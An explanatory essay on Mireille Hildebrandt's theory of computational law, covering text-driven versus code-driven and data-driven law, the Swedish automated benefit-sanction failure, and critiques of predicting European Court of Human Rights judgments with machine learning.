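# Mireille Hildebrandt on computational law, legal protection by design and AI regulation

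## Hildebrandt's career and her claim that modern law depends on printed text

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who writes about how law changes when computers take over work that lawyers, officials and judges have so far done with written texts. Her central claim is that the protection modern law gives people, above all the chance to dispute a decision before an independent court, depends on law being written and printed language that somebody has to interpret. Software works differently, so she argues that nobody should assume the protection will survive the change. She uses the term text-driven law for law as it now exists, meaning the statutes, judgments and contracts that people read and argue over. She contrasts it with code-driven law, in which programmers write legal norms in computer code, and data-driven law, in which machine learning finds patterns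 in legal texts and case files. The term computational law covers both code-driven and data-driven law.

### Life and work

Hildebrandt began in cultural anthropology before she switched to law, according to a profile by the analyst firm KuppingerCole. She took her law degree at Leiden and wrote a doctoral thesis at Rotterdam on the philosophy of criminal law, using legal anthropology and legal history to interpret punishment, according to bepress's profile *Mireille Hildebrandt*. From 2002 she worked on secondment at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS). She became a research professor there and co-directed the group from 2019 to 2024, according to LSTS's *Mireille Hildebrandt*. She also held a part-time chair in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen and taught law to master's students of computer science from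 2011. The British Academy elected her an International Fellow in 2022. She was professor emerita by September 2026, according to *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek* (Baijens, 2026). The piece introduces an interview with her and lists the questions she would put to any innovation: which problem it solves and for whom, which problem it leaves unsolved and whose problem that is, and what new problems it creates and for whom.

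Hildebrandt wrote her two main books for different readers. *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) is a work of philosophy. *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020) is an open-access textbook that explains law to the kind of student she taught in Nijmegen. She dedicated the textbook to Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, for his view that technologies reinvent people while people invent technologies.

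The textbook came out of Hildebrandt's largest project, Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law (COHUBICOL), which the European Research Council funded from 2019 to the end of 2023. The EU contributed about €2.5 million, according to CORDIS, its database of research projects. Lawyers in Brussels and computer scientists in Nijmegen asked whether the output of legal software should ever count as law, and how that would affect a person's ability to get a legal remedy. According to the project's final report on CORDIS, they produced a vocabulary of legal concepts for developers, a vocabulary of computer science for lawyers, a typology of legal technologies and two long research studies. Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver, a postdoctoral researcher on the team, also founded the *Journal of Cross-disciplinary Research in Computational Law*. Its format follows from the project's method.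 Reviewers from the authors' own discipline judge a paper, and once the editors accept it, they invite a scholar from the other discipline to write a short reply, which the authors then answer.

### From a printed page to an independent court

Hildebrandt states her central thesis most fully in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, a chapter for COHUBICOL. Positive law is law that somebody has laid down, or posited. Her argument starts from the idea that text is a technology, which lawyers rarely notice because they work with text all day.

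In face-to-face conversation, a speaker can correct a listener who misunderstands, but a writer is absent when the reader reads. Printing increases this distance because copies reach faraway people the author will never meet, and they outlast the author. The legislature that passed a statute may since have been replaced in an election. Readers therefore have to work out the meaning without asking the author, although they can't choose any meaning they like, since a text that could mean anything would mean nothing.

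Suppose a statute makes it a crime to enter a computer system "without authorisation", and a researcher logs in with a default password printed in the manufacturer's manual. The prosecutor argues that the password was a barrier and the researcher bypassed it, while the researcher argues that printing it in the manual invited people to log in. Both readings fit the words, and the legislators who passed the statute may have had neither case in mind. Someone has to settle the dispute, or the next researcher will have no guidance from the law. Whoever settles it has to give reasons that answer the arguments on both sides, because the decision will shape how people read the statute from then on.

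If the government that wrote or applies a rule also decides what it means, it judges its own case. Hildebrandt calls this rule by law, in which those in power use law to enforce their own reading of their own norms. Under the rule of law, independent courts have the final say on what a rule means, even against the legislature. She supports this with an unusual reading of Montesquieu, who described the judge as the "mouth of the law". The phrase is usually taken as a demand that judges apply rules mechanically. Following the legal philosopher René Foqué and the historian Schönfeld, she compares the phrase with an older maxim that the king was the mouth of the law. On this reading, Montesquieu was taking the final say away from the ruler.

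If a legislature knows that an independent court will interpret its statutes, it has a reason to write them carefully, because the court may apply them to the government too. Hildebrandt compares this to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

Hildebrandt therefore argues that legal certainty requires more than rules with fixed meanings. It combines predictability with contestability, the possibility of disputing how a norm applies. She also sees the ambiguity of ordinary language as a strength, because it lets courts adapt old words to new circumstances and gives people grounds to challenge an interpretation. She contrasts this view with legalism, which treats law as rules to apply mechanically, and links legalism to legal positivism, which separates what the law is from what it ought to be. Positivists would probably object to that link, since a theorist can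 hold that law and morality are separate without thinking that judges apply rules mechanically.

A more practical worry is that ambiguity helps those who can pay someone to argue about it, and most people who receive an unfavourable decision never see a courtroom. Hildebrandt partly concedes this, remarking that nobody can take legal protection for granted under text-driven law either. Her thesis concerns the protection that written law makes possible, and whether people get that protection depends on courts, legal aid and much else.

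### Doing things with words

A court's ruling changes the researcher's legal position from suspect to either convict or free person. Lawyers call such a change a legal effect, and Hildebrandt explains it through the theory of speech acts, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words*. In this theory, some utterances, under the right conditions, change the world instead of describing it. For example, a couple becomes married when an official with the power to marry them declares them married, even though nothing physical about them has changed.

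A contract of sale works in the same way. Once buyer and seller agree, the buyer owes the price and the seller owes the goods. These obligations exist because legislation or case law attaches them to that kind of act. The agreement does not physically cause them, and nobody could derive them by logic from the sounds the two people made. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the study on text-driven law, therefore says that speech acts constitute legal effect. Hildebrandt borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Dewey to explain that such facts are artificial but still real, just as an artificial lake is still a lake.

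Legal effect also distinguishes legal power from mere influence. An attorney's plea may persuade the judge, and a scholar's treatise may shape a whole line of judgments, but only the judgment has legal effect. Throughout her later work, Hildebrandt asks whether the output of a computer program that drafts, predicts or advises has legal effect itself or only influences it.

To explain what should guide judges in using this power, Hildebrandt relies on Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher of the early twentieth century. He held that law serves three aims: justice (equal treatment), legal certainty (settled rules) and purposiveness (usefulness for policy), which Hildebrandt usually calls instrumentality. In practice these aims conflict. Suppose a badly injured worker files a claim one day after the deadline. Legal certainty favours rejecting it, justice may favour hearing it, and a delay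 of one day hardly affects the deadline's purpose of keeping old disputes out of the courts. Radbruch offered no formula for such cases and did not consider the lack of one a defect. Hildebrandt agrees, since always putting one aim first would reduce law to morality, formal rule-following or policy. She wants judges to keep all three aims in play while still deciding the case. That takes judgement, which in her view is a different activity from calculation.

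### Affordance and mode of existence

Hildebrandt describes the link between law and print using the term "affordance", which the psychologist James Gibson invented. In *Affordance*, she follows him in defining it as what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. For example, the surface of a pond supports a water strider, but a beetle drowns there. She extends the idea from physical surroundings to institutions. She calls modern law an affordance *of* print because print made this kind of law possible, and legal protection an affordance *for* people because this kind of law makes it possible for them to resist the state.

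"Mode of existence" comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who studied how France's highest administrative court makes its decisions. The phrase means that law exists in its own way, different from science, politics or religion. For Latour, the difference lies mostly in how lawyers speak and reason. The legal anthropologist Alain Pottage complained that this makes law look like nothing but speech, with no material world of its own, and COHUBICOL cites his complaint to mark where Hildebrandt departs from Latour. She focuses on the material that carries law. If law's mode of existence depends on ink, paper and the printing press, a new carrier may give law a new mode of existence.

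Some legal theorists would dispute Hildebrandt's claim because they hold that law is immaterial and independent even of the documents that contain it, so that a statute stays the same on parchment, on paper or on a server. *Law Without Matter* (Dudek, 2023) rejects this position for assuming that meaning can exist without a carrier. That seems right, but it isn't enough to establish Hildebrandt's claim. Even if law always requires some carrier, the choice of carrier may not change what law can do. She therefore has to show what print in particular contributed, which she tries to do through the chain of steps from absent author to independent court.

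### The thesis in terms of information

In her 2015 Chorley Lecture, an annual lecture of the *Modern Law Review*, Hildebrandt restated the thesis in terms that computer scientists would recognise. *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (Hildebrandt, 2016) begins with two meanings of the verb "to inform". It can mean to tell somebody about something, or to give something shape, as the Latin *informare* did. English keeps the second sense when one judgment "informs" another. A legal database informs in the first sense when it reports that registering a deed transfers a house. The registration itself informs in the second sense, because it makes the buyer the owner. Engineers who treat law as content to search and retrieve are therefore right, up to a point, about the study of law, but wrong about its practice.

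She then turns to Claude Shannon, whose mathematical theory of communication underlies digital technology. Shannon measured information by how surprising an outcome is, so an outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A judgment that everyone was certain of carries zero bits and one as uncertain as a coin toss carries one bit, regardless of what the judgment means. Shannon wanted to send messages quickly and accurately, so he looked for redundancy, meaning signs that the sender can drop because the receiver can restore them, like the vowels in Hildebrandt's example sentence. She argues that law needs its redundancy because the surplus in legal language leaves room for several readings and for shifts in meaning over time.

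The contrast is vivid, but it uses "redundancy" in two senses. In Shannon's theory, redundancy helps the receiver rule out errors and recover the one message that was sent, whereas the redundancy Hildebrandt values in legal language keeps more than one reading possible. She herself notes that Shannon's term concerns signs and not meaning, so the comparison works better as a warning about what engineers may discard than as an application of his theory.

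She draws more from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control through messages and feedback. A government can steer a population by publishing rules, and elections and independent courts let the population steer the government in return. Hildebrandt describes constitutional democracy as an early and very successful cybernetic system with feedback running both ways. Writing matters to this system because people can step back from a written norm, examine it and object to it. She classes norms that steer people without their noticing as discipline or nudging, not law.

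Her worry about machine learning follows from the same idea. People guess how others will interpret their actions, and those others guess in return. Sociologists call this double contingency, and Hildebrandt connects it with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whose 1973 essay "The Model of the Text" compares actions to texts. A written text can reach readers its author never intended, and an action is likewise open to interpretations that the person who took it cannot control. Positive law makes these guesses more reliable, because it lets people know roughly how others, and ultimately a court, will interpret what they do. Profiling systems disrupt this mutual guessing, because they predict our behaviour and we have no access to their predictions.

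### *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* and its reviewers

*Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, which Hildebrandt published in the year of the lecture, places the thesis within a larger story, in which an information society gives way to a data-driven one whose systems predict what people will do and act first. Jewell's (2016) review is the best guide to the book's structure. Hildebrandt opens with short scenes from the life of a woman named Diana, whose surroundings adapt to her before she asks. The first part deals with the machines, which Hildebrandt credits with a "mindless agency" because they perceive and act without understanding anything. It also introduces the "onlife", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for a world in which online and offline have merged. In the middle part, she matches threats with fundamental rights, such as criminal profiling with the presumption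 of innocence. She also treats privacy as a public good as well as a private one, and looks to Japanese culture for another way of living with animated things. The last part turns to law itself. It presents seven "hallmarks" of modern law that she traces to script and print, and then legal protection by design, her proposal for building rights and the possibility of contest into computer systems.

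Jewell admired the book's depth and precision and thought it succeeded both as a study of technology and as an inquiry into the nature of law. His one reservation was that readers who wanted an early discussion of data protection law would have to wait, and he found the late legal chapters in many ways the most satisfying. Hildebrandt puts these chapters late because she refuses to assume that existing legal categories fit the new problems, but this means a lawyer has to read a long way before reaching the claim about print that her argument depends on.

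The journal *Critical Analysis of Law* published reviews by the scholars Roger Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Julie Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab. In *Affording Fundamental Rights*, Cohen (2017) argued that if technology shapes beliefs and choices before anyone acts on them, a human right that protects only the act comes too late. Lawyers therefore need to extend rights to what an environment makes possible.

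Kerr (2017), in *The Devil Is in the Defaults*, picked out what looks like a minor theme in the book, the settings that apply when nobody chooses otherwise. He sorted them into four kinds. Natural defaults, such as the limits of human memory, change when a technology like writing appears. Legal defaults fill the gaps that parties leave, and courts and legislators control them with the public good in mind. Normative defaults are habits so established that breaking them gives offence. Technological defaults are the factory settings of devices and services, and they troubled him most, because private companies alone decide whether anyone may change them. He wanted legislation to set them for maximum privacy.

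Kerr also changed the question from whether smart technologies endanger the rule of law, as Hildebrandt asks, to whether they could ever *legitimately* displace it. When Kerr (2019) posted the essay on his website, he left little doubt that his answer was no. His objection is harder to answer than hers, because a well-designed system might one day resolve her worry by giving people a real way to contest decisions, but his objection would remain if the system had displaced the rule of law to do so.

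### The charge of technological determinism

Hildebrandt has repeatedly rejected the obvious objection that her account is technologically determinist, with the printing press causing the rule of law. A footnote to the Chorley Lecture distinguishes affording something from causing it. *Law As an Affordance* (Hildebrandt, 2016), her reply to the five reviewers, rejects economic, political and social determinism as well as the technological kind. COHUBICOL states most directly that print afforded the rule of law as a practice, which people then had to build into institutions, but did not cause or logically imply it.

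History supports Hildebrandt's view that print alone was not enough to bind rulers to the law. Song China printed its penal code in the tenth century, but its emperors kept final authority over what the law meant. In her own account, European rulers used printed legislation to govern more effectively before anyone forced them to obey it.

Her wording is not always so careful, however. The same chapter that denies causation describes the need for interpretation as "triggering" the need for closure, and it calls the ability to contest "inevitable". The two can be reconciled if some steps from print to modern law are more certain than others. Readers almost necessarily have to interpret a text whose author is absent, and they are nearly as certain to disagree about it. But print does not by itself produce a judge whom the king cannot dismiss. People had to fight for that independence, and they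 can lose it even if printing continues.

It is harder to say whether print was necessary. More than two centuries before Gutenberg, English royal courts were hearing arguments about the wording of writs, and barons had put limits on a king in Magna Carta. Hildebrandt can answer that handwriting already separates text from author and that print greatly extended the effect, and she does write that interpretation became *more* prominent as printing spread. But that answer implies that the rule of law owes its origin to writing in general and that print's contribution is a matter of degree. It also makes it more plausible that another medium could support the same institutions, provided people build them again. She accepts this possibility, which is why she proposes designing protection into computer systems instead of keeping computers out of law.

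## Her case against writing law as computer code

In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) explains why she doubts that computer code can replace text as the medium of law. Code is the obvious candidate to succeed print, since governments already use it to calculate taxes and pay benefits. Code-driven law can come from a legislature, a public agency, the police or a party to a contract. Some programs carry out the result themselves, while others leave that to an official. Her example of a smart contract, a contract in code that executes itself, is car insurance whose premium rises when the car detects that the driver is tired or taking risks. She focuses on the fact that somebody has to decide in advance how tired a driver must be before the premium rises.

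### One rule as text and as code

Her argument rests on three constraints that apply to code but not to ordinary language. Programmers have to formalise a rule as "if this, then that", because computers work by deduction. They have to remove ambiguity from its terms, because a computer can't deduce anything from a condition whose scope is unclear. They also can't assume that the finished set of rules is complete and consistent, since mathematics limits how far anyone can verify that code is correct.

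Swedish unemployment benefits show what happens when a legal rule is turned into code. Jobseekers must report each month what they have done to find work, or risk a warning or a suspension of benefits. *Aktivitetsrapportering* (2018), a report by IAF, the inspectorate that supervises the country's unemployment insurance, describes both the rule and the software that the public employment service used to apply it.

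Under the written rule, officials must check in each case whether a jobseeker who submitted no report had an acceptable reason. Suppose one jobseeker was in hospital on the last day and another was looking after a neighbour's children. The official will probably excuse the patient and may doubt the babysitter. But the babysitter can argue that the words cover her case too, and if the dispute reaches a court, the court's reasons will help the next official. If a third jobseeker handed in a paper form on time but nobody at the office entered it into the computer, he needs no excuse, because he did submit his report.

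The software used a simpler condition. If the system had no report on record after the deadline, it automatically created a notice that could lead to a sanction, and caseworkers had one working day to stop it. To write this condition, somebody had to replace "submitted" with "registered", and the two differ when an office receives a form but doesn't register it. The patient, the babysitter and the man with the paper form all trigger the same notice. In the procedure that IAF described, a separate unit or an unemployment fund was supposed to consider their reasons before imposing a sanction. If the program also imposes the sanction, nobody considers their reasons until they complain.

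Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". A legislature enacts a written rule, an official applies it and a court has the final say. When the rule is a self-executing program, whoever translates it into code settles what it means for everyone at once, which removes the separation between legislator, executive and court.

Her third constraint adds less than it seems to. She connects it with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The program for a single benefit is usually much simpler than that. Engineers can prove that some programs do what their specification requires, but such a proof doesn't show that the specification matches the law. Sileno (2024), a computer scientist in Amsterdam, points out in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, a reply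 to Hildebrandt, that a formal system can guarantee valid conclusions even if nobody knows whether its makers considered all the relevant facts and rules. The problem is the translation from ordinary language, which her first two constraints already cover.

### What went wrong in Sweden

Hildebrandt cites the failure of the Swedish system in a footnote, as an example of software that stops benefits when it flags somebody as a probable fraudster. The system actually checked whether jobseekers were meeting their obligations and issued warnings or withheld payments if they weren't, according to Wills in *Sweden*, a news report for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. Officials began to investigate when the system failed to produce letters they were expecting. Their review, finished in 2018, found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were probably wrong, according to the broadcaster SVT. The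 agency switched the system off that autumn and gave the work back to people, but did not tell the public.

The agency counted 500,000 automated decisions on warnings or sanctions. According to the headline of Wills's report, up to 70,000 unemployed people lost payments, but the article never explains that figure. Applying SVT's percentages to the agency's total gives 50,000 to 75,000, so the headline figure may come from a similar calculation. But that would count decisions, not people, and some of the decisions were only warnings.

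The agency blamed problems with its website and registering reports submitted by hand. IAF had warned in June 2018 that late registration was starting sanction cases on false grounds. It had also found that the software sent notices about people who had used up their 450 days of benefit and so had no payment left to lose. A different agency held that information, and staff tracked these people in a spreadsheet and corrected the decisions once a month.

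This only partly supports Hildebrandt's argument. A clerk working from the same incomplete records could have made the same mistakes, and the code failed without any unforeseen event. Human discretion had also served the law imperfectly. IAF criticised caseworkers who had privately agreed to excuse some jobseekers from reporting, with no basis in the rules. The failure fits her point about the lost distance much better, because the system issued wrong decisions in bulk before anyone had checked them, and the agency promised corrections only to people who got in touch. In Australia, too, iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported five IT errors in a government system, dating back to 2018.

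AlgorithmWatch's *Sweden*, a country chapter from 2020, found that the agency was still automating the handling of monthly reports after the failure. Two years later, the agency won an international award for automatic, risk-based reviews of those reports. WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022) quotes a head of department who credits the reviews with improving legal certainty and uniformity.

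### Why more sub-rules do not help

Hildebrandt distinguishes legal certainty from uniformity. Legalism offers uniformity, and she uses her colleague Laurence Diver's term "computational legalism" for code that promises perfect execution. In her view, legal certainty requires what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity, meaning that a decision has to fit both the existing law and the principles behind it. A program can treat everyone identically and still apply a bad reading of the rule.

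Hildebrandt argues that computer code "freezes the future" because the people who write it decide today what a term will mean in cases nobody has seen yet. It also "scales the past" because they can draw only on cases they already know, and the program then applies their conclusions to everyone.

Hildebrandt concludes that sub-rules will always lag behind open terms such as "acceptable reason". A programmer could respond to the Swedish failure by adding a sub-rule for paper forms, then one for hospital stays and another for days when the website is down. Each sub-rule repairs a problem that has already happened, and the next jobseeker turns up with a reason that isn't on the list. The words "acceptable reason" already cover that jobseeker, because officials and courts can work out what they mean when the case arrives. Better research would not close the gap, she argues, because people keep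 changing what they do in response to one another and to the rules. Machine learning doesn't close it either, since somebody still has to set the score at which the system acts.

Written law contains many rigid thresholds too, and a limit of 450 days is as fixed in a regulation as it is in a program. But a court can sometimes interpret even a deadline in light of its purpose, while a program can allow exceptions only if someone has provided for them beforehand. That provision could be as simple as a rule that sends every objection to an official. Hildebrandt writes that where code fails to foresee a situation, people must be able to appeal on grounds like good faith or unreasonableness, which brings the ambiguity back in. Her argument therefore applies only to code that provides no such recourse.

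However, she doubts that people will remain able to appeal automated decisions freely. If many people appeal, automation saves less money, and she expects legislatures to respond by restricting appeals and companies by writing waivers into their contracts. She offers no data for this prediction, but it is plausible.

Smart contracts raise the same problem between private parties. If the program does something that one party could not reasonably have expected, it matters whether the code *is* the agreement or only evidence of what the parties agreed in words, and whether accepting the code meant giving up the right to go to court. Hildebrandt thinks fixed code will inevitably apply to some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should cover. Sileno adds that programs in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, consist of instructions to perform actions, so programmers can't translate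 a prohibition directly into the language.

### Rules people can break and devices that leave no choice

The idea that software regulates people predates Hildebrandt's work on it. In the 1990s the American law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the slogan "code is law". He compared internet software to architecture, which constrains people as walls do, and treated it as an alternative to legal and social norms. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) places Hildebrandt in the tradition that followed, along with Roger Brownsword, who reviewed her 2015 book.

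In 2008, Hildebrandt distinguished legal from technological normativity. A driver can break a speed limit and then dispute the fine, but an engine limiter prevents speeding, so there is no fine to dispute. She calls technology regulative when it only influences behavior, as a chime does when it reminds drivers to fasten their seat belts. When a device makes the breach impossible, she calls it constitutive of what people do. It can have this effect even if nobody intended to lay down a rule. Hildebrandt insists that law and code differ, contrary to Lessig's slogan "code is law", and in 2020 she concluded that code-driven "law" is really public administration or technological management.

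Brownsword's standard example of what he calls "technological management" is a golf cart. A club can penalise players who drive off the path, or it can buy carts that use GPS to stay on it. Brownsword denies that the new carts impose a norm, because players no longer have to think about what they ought to do, only about what they can do. Much of his disagreement with Hildebrandt is over the word "normativity", which she uses more broadly, for patterns of behaviour that are close to habits, so for her the cart still has it.

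Ződi and Bódig make more progress by asking whom a norm still guides. The norm no longer guides the players, but it does guide whoever is responsible for the carts' settings. They therefore reject Brownsword's label, and also Hildebrandt's separate category of technological normativity, because that category leaves out designers' intentions and duties.

They also think that theorists overstate the contrast between law and code by focusing on the wrong kind of law. Negligence law requires people to take care without specifying how, but a building regulation may require a particular type of fire alarm. Modern states have produced masses of such compliance rules, especially since the 1960s and 1970s, and many would be easy to turn into a checklist or a program. Regulators can first encourage software that helps people comply and later make it compulsory. Once the software prevents any breach,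 regulators no longer need to state the duty.

On this account, institutions drive the change as much as technology does. Voters want more regulation, but governments struggle to pay for enforcing it, so automation becomes hard to resist. The Swedish case supports this. Three weeks before the failure became public, the employment service announced it would lay off up to 4,500 of its 13,500 staff, and AlgorithmWatch found that budget cuts had increased the service's need to automate.

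Ződi and Bódig show convincingly that code continues an older trend. They do less to answer Hildebrandt's worry about protection, which they deliberately set aside, and they grant that courts lose influence over the law where software prevents breaches. A builder can still argue before a judge that a different alarm meets the regulation, but a software designer's duties are little help to a jobseeker who can't invoke them. Their analysis also concerns systems that make a breach impossible or very difficult, whereas people could miss the deadline under the Swedish software and were then punished for it. Hildebrandt's chapter deals mostly with automated decisions like the Swedish ones.

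### Rules as Code and "effect on legal effect"

Hildebrandt's *Introductory Address* (2023) narrows her target by reserving the term computational law for systems whose output itself has legal effect, such as legislation in code that has the force of law. She concludes that computational law in this sense has no future in constitutional democracies. This is partly a forecast, since she guesses that China has invested in such law while most Western countries seem to reject it. Her conclusion also rests on her idea of the rule of law. She argues that people who hope to close the gap between a rule and its execution misunderstand the rule of law, because that gap allows an independent court to step in.

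The forecast is open to question. Sweden had already let software withhold payments, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the municipality of Trelleborg fully automated its decisions on social benefits. If those decisions changed what people were entitled to, computational law in the narrow sense existed in a constitutional democracy before she ruled it out. She could reply that the legal effect comes from the authority that takes responsibility for the decision. That reply is convincing only if a person at the authority can overrule the program and sometimes does. Her conclusion is easier to defend for legislation, because most citizens and legislators could not read a statute written in code.

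She worries more about tools without legal force, because they can have an "effect on legal effect". Her main example is Rules as Code, a movement to write legislation in code alongside the usual text. Its supporters point out that coding a draft exposes contradictions and ambiguities. Hildebrandt suspects that legislatures will start limiting themselves to what computers can handle, even if only the natural-language version counts as law. Coding a draft can improve a bill by revealing a misplaced "or", but it can also lead a drafter to replace "acceptable reason" with a list that is easier to code, which removes a ground for appeal.

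A later case from the Swedish employment service is clearer than any of her own examples. In April 2025 the agency removed a man from a labour-market programme and sent the decision to his digital mailbox. In place of the reasons, the decision said "sent separately", because the full reasons exceeded the software's character limit. The paper letter containing them came back undelivered, and he learned of the decision a month later. The character limit had no legal force, but it made it harder for him to find out what he could contest. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik* (2026), a ruling by Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, found limits of between 400 and 2,000 characters in the agency's systems. The ombudsman concluded that the agency was fitting its work to the software's design, when the design should have followed the law.

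### Rules that are already algorithms

Some legal rules already resemble computer programs. If a tax takes 20% of income above 10,000, the amount due on an income *I* is 0.2 × max(0, *I* − 10,000), so an income of 15,000 produces a bill of 1,000. Nobody gains from leaving that calculation open to interpretation. Hildebrandt herself asks whether such norms are inherently algorithmic, so that automating them would make the law more certain and even easier to contest. She cites Catala, a programming language for the law that Denis Merigoux and two colleagues published in 2021.

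She leaves the question open. The answer is probably yes for the calculation itself, but not for everything that goes into it. Taxpayers rarely dispute the multiplication, but they may well dispute whether a gift from an employer counts as income, and someone has to decide that before a program can start. Publishing the formula would help taxpayers by separating the part that only needs checking from the part that is open to argument.

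Sileno wants to keep that second part open inside the system. He agrees with Hildebrandt that today's technology merges enactment, interpretation and application, but he sees this as a gap in engineering and asks what would happen if designers separated the three again. He proposes a level of design called normware, alongside hardware and software, for everything in a system that guides behaviour, decides what counts as what, or sets expectations. A code-driven system does exactly what its instructions require, while in a code-guided system other directives can intervene and sometimes override them. Sileno assumes that any formalisation may be wrong, so he wants systems in which people can appeal decisions, courts can overrule them, and the rulings feed back into the code.

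In the Swedish example, a missing record would then count as provisional evidence that a jobseeker had not reported. An objection from the man with the paper form would suspend the sanction, and a ruling that handing in a form counts as submitting it would change how the system treats everyone after him. People can only challenge the system this way if they can find out what its code does. This proved possible in Trelleborg, where a court ordered the municipality to make its source code public after a journalist appealed, but the software company then released it with residents' names and identity numbers still inside.

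Sileno's paper is conceptual and does not test a working system, but it shows that the "one stroke" is a design choice and not a property of all code. The harder question is who should hear the appeal. If another program decides which objections succeed, somebody has to formalise the grounds for objecting, and Hildebrandt's argument about sub-rules applies again. If an independent court decides, Sileno's position is very close to that of Hildebrandt, who also wants engineers to build in ways to contest the machine's decisions.

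## Her critique of machine learning that predicts judges and profiles people

Code-driven law starts from a legal rule that programmers translate into code, even if they do it badly. In data-driven law, a program instead finds patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to the next case. In *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Hildebrandt (2017) thought this might work far better than earlier attempts to automate legal argument through logic. She recalled the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that the life of the law is experience rather than logic. Machine learning draws on experience of a kind, in the form of data. Hildebrandt's objections concern what counts as a prediction and what courts and companies do with predictions.

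### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to predict the European Court of Human Rights' decisions from text alone in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They collected 584 judgments about torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights in half of them, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

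The researchers removed the part of each judgment that states the outcome. From the rest they took the 2,000 most frequent words and phrases of up to four words, measured how often each appeared, and grouped related phrases into topics. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the frequencies in a case, the program predicts a violation when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* is greater than zero, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The program was right 79% of the time on average. The section on the facts of the case predicted the outcome best, which the researchers took as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to facts than to legal rules.

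However, the court writes that section as part of the judgment. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare the exercise to "predicting" what a judge had for breakfast from a report on what was on the plate. A court that has decided to find a violation may describe the facts in a way that supports its decision. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this, but they had no access to the parties' applications and briefs, so they used the published judgments as a rough substitute. They argued that the parties seldom dispute the facts by that stage. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a lawyer with a new case doesn't have the court's summary of the facts.

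The selection of cases creates another problem. In 2015 the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected more than 80,000 applications at an earlier stage, mostly on procedural grounds. It does not report the rejected applications, so the program could not learn from them. Most applicants first need to know whether the court will hear their case.

In her lecture slides *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, Hildebrandt calls this kind of mistake data leakage. Information from after the event gets into the inputs, and the prediction becomes a description. The mistake is common. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who both worked on Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project, surveyed more than 150 papers for *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023) and found that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions.

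Researchers can avoid leakage by using only documents that existed before the decision. Accuracy tends to fall when a program trained on older cases predicts newer ones, but it can still be better than guessing. Markou (2026) writes in *Engineered Autopoiesis* that the legal scholars Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie report accuracy above 90% for their own models in one area of American tax law. Hildebrandt therefore needs more than the flaws of early studies to make her case against judgment prediction.

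### Why a forecast is not a judgment

Her most general point about method is that nobody can train an algorithm on future data. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) starts with checkers, which a program can learn from practice games because the rules stay the same. People's behaviour has no such fixed rules, so a pattern that fits all the past data may fail on the next case. She cites the mathematician David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats every other on average across all possible problems. But that average includes worlds in which the past is unrelated to the future, so the theorems can't show that prediction will fail in a court whose judges mostly follow precedent.

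Lawyers can't learn from the future either, so her distinction has to rest on what a court can do with the past. A single ruling can immediately overturn a long line of cases, whereas one more example hardly changes a statistical model trained on thousands. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns to this effect. This contrast has weakened, since a language model can take account of a new ruling without retraining if the ruling is supplied with the question.

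Hildebrandt argues in her slides that a program's high accuracy in predicting judgments could itself stifle the law's development. If judges start to follow the predictions, their decisions will resemble past decisions more closely, and the program will look more accurate. Courts have already tried tools that could have this effect. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, a chapter for COHUBICOL, McBride describes a three-month trial in two French appeal courts of software meant to reduce variation between judges. She also describes a system in Shanghai that can alert judges when a draft judgment departs from earlier similar cases. The alert has no legal force, but a judge who ignores it may have to explain why.

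People also change their behaviour once they know about a prediction. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Aletras and colleagues suggested that their method could help the court deal first with cases where a violation seems very likely. Hildebrandt expects people to game such a system, presumably because lawyers would learn which phrases raise the score. She also expects it to favour violations that its model can easily detect, so an applicant with a new kind of complaint would wait longer.

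She thinks this problem is more fundamental than gaming because of double contingency, people's mutual guessing about one another. Pasquale and Cashwell compare judgment prediction to forecasting a storm from the records of thousands of earlier storms. Unlike storms, lawyers and judges can change their behavior in response to a prediction. This makes predictions less reliable but not useless, since insurers and litigants routinely work with imperfect forecasts.

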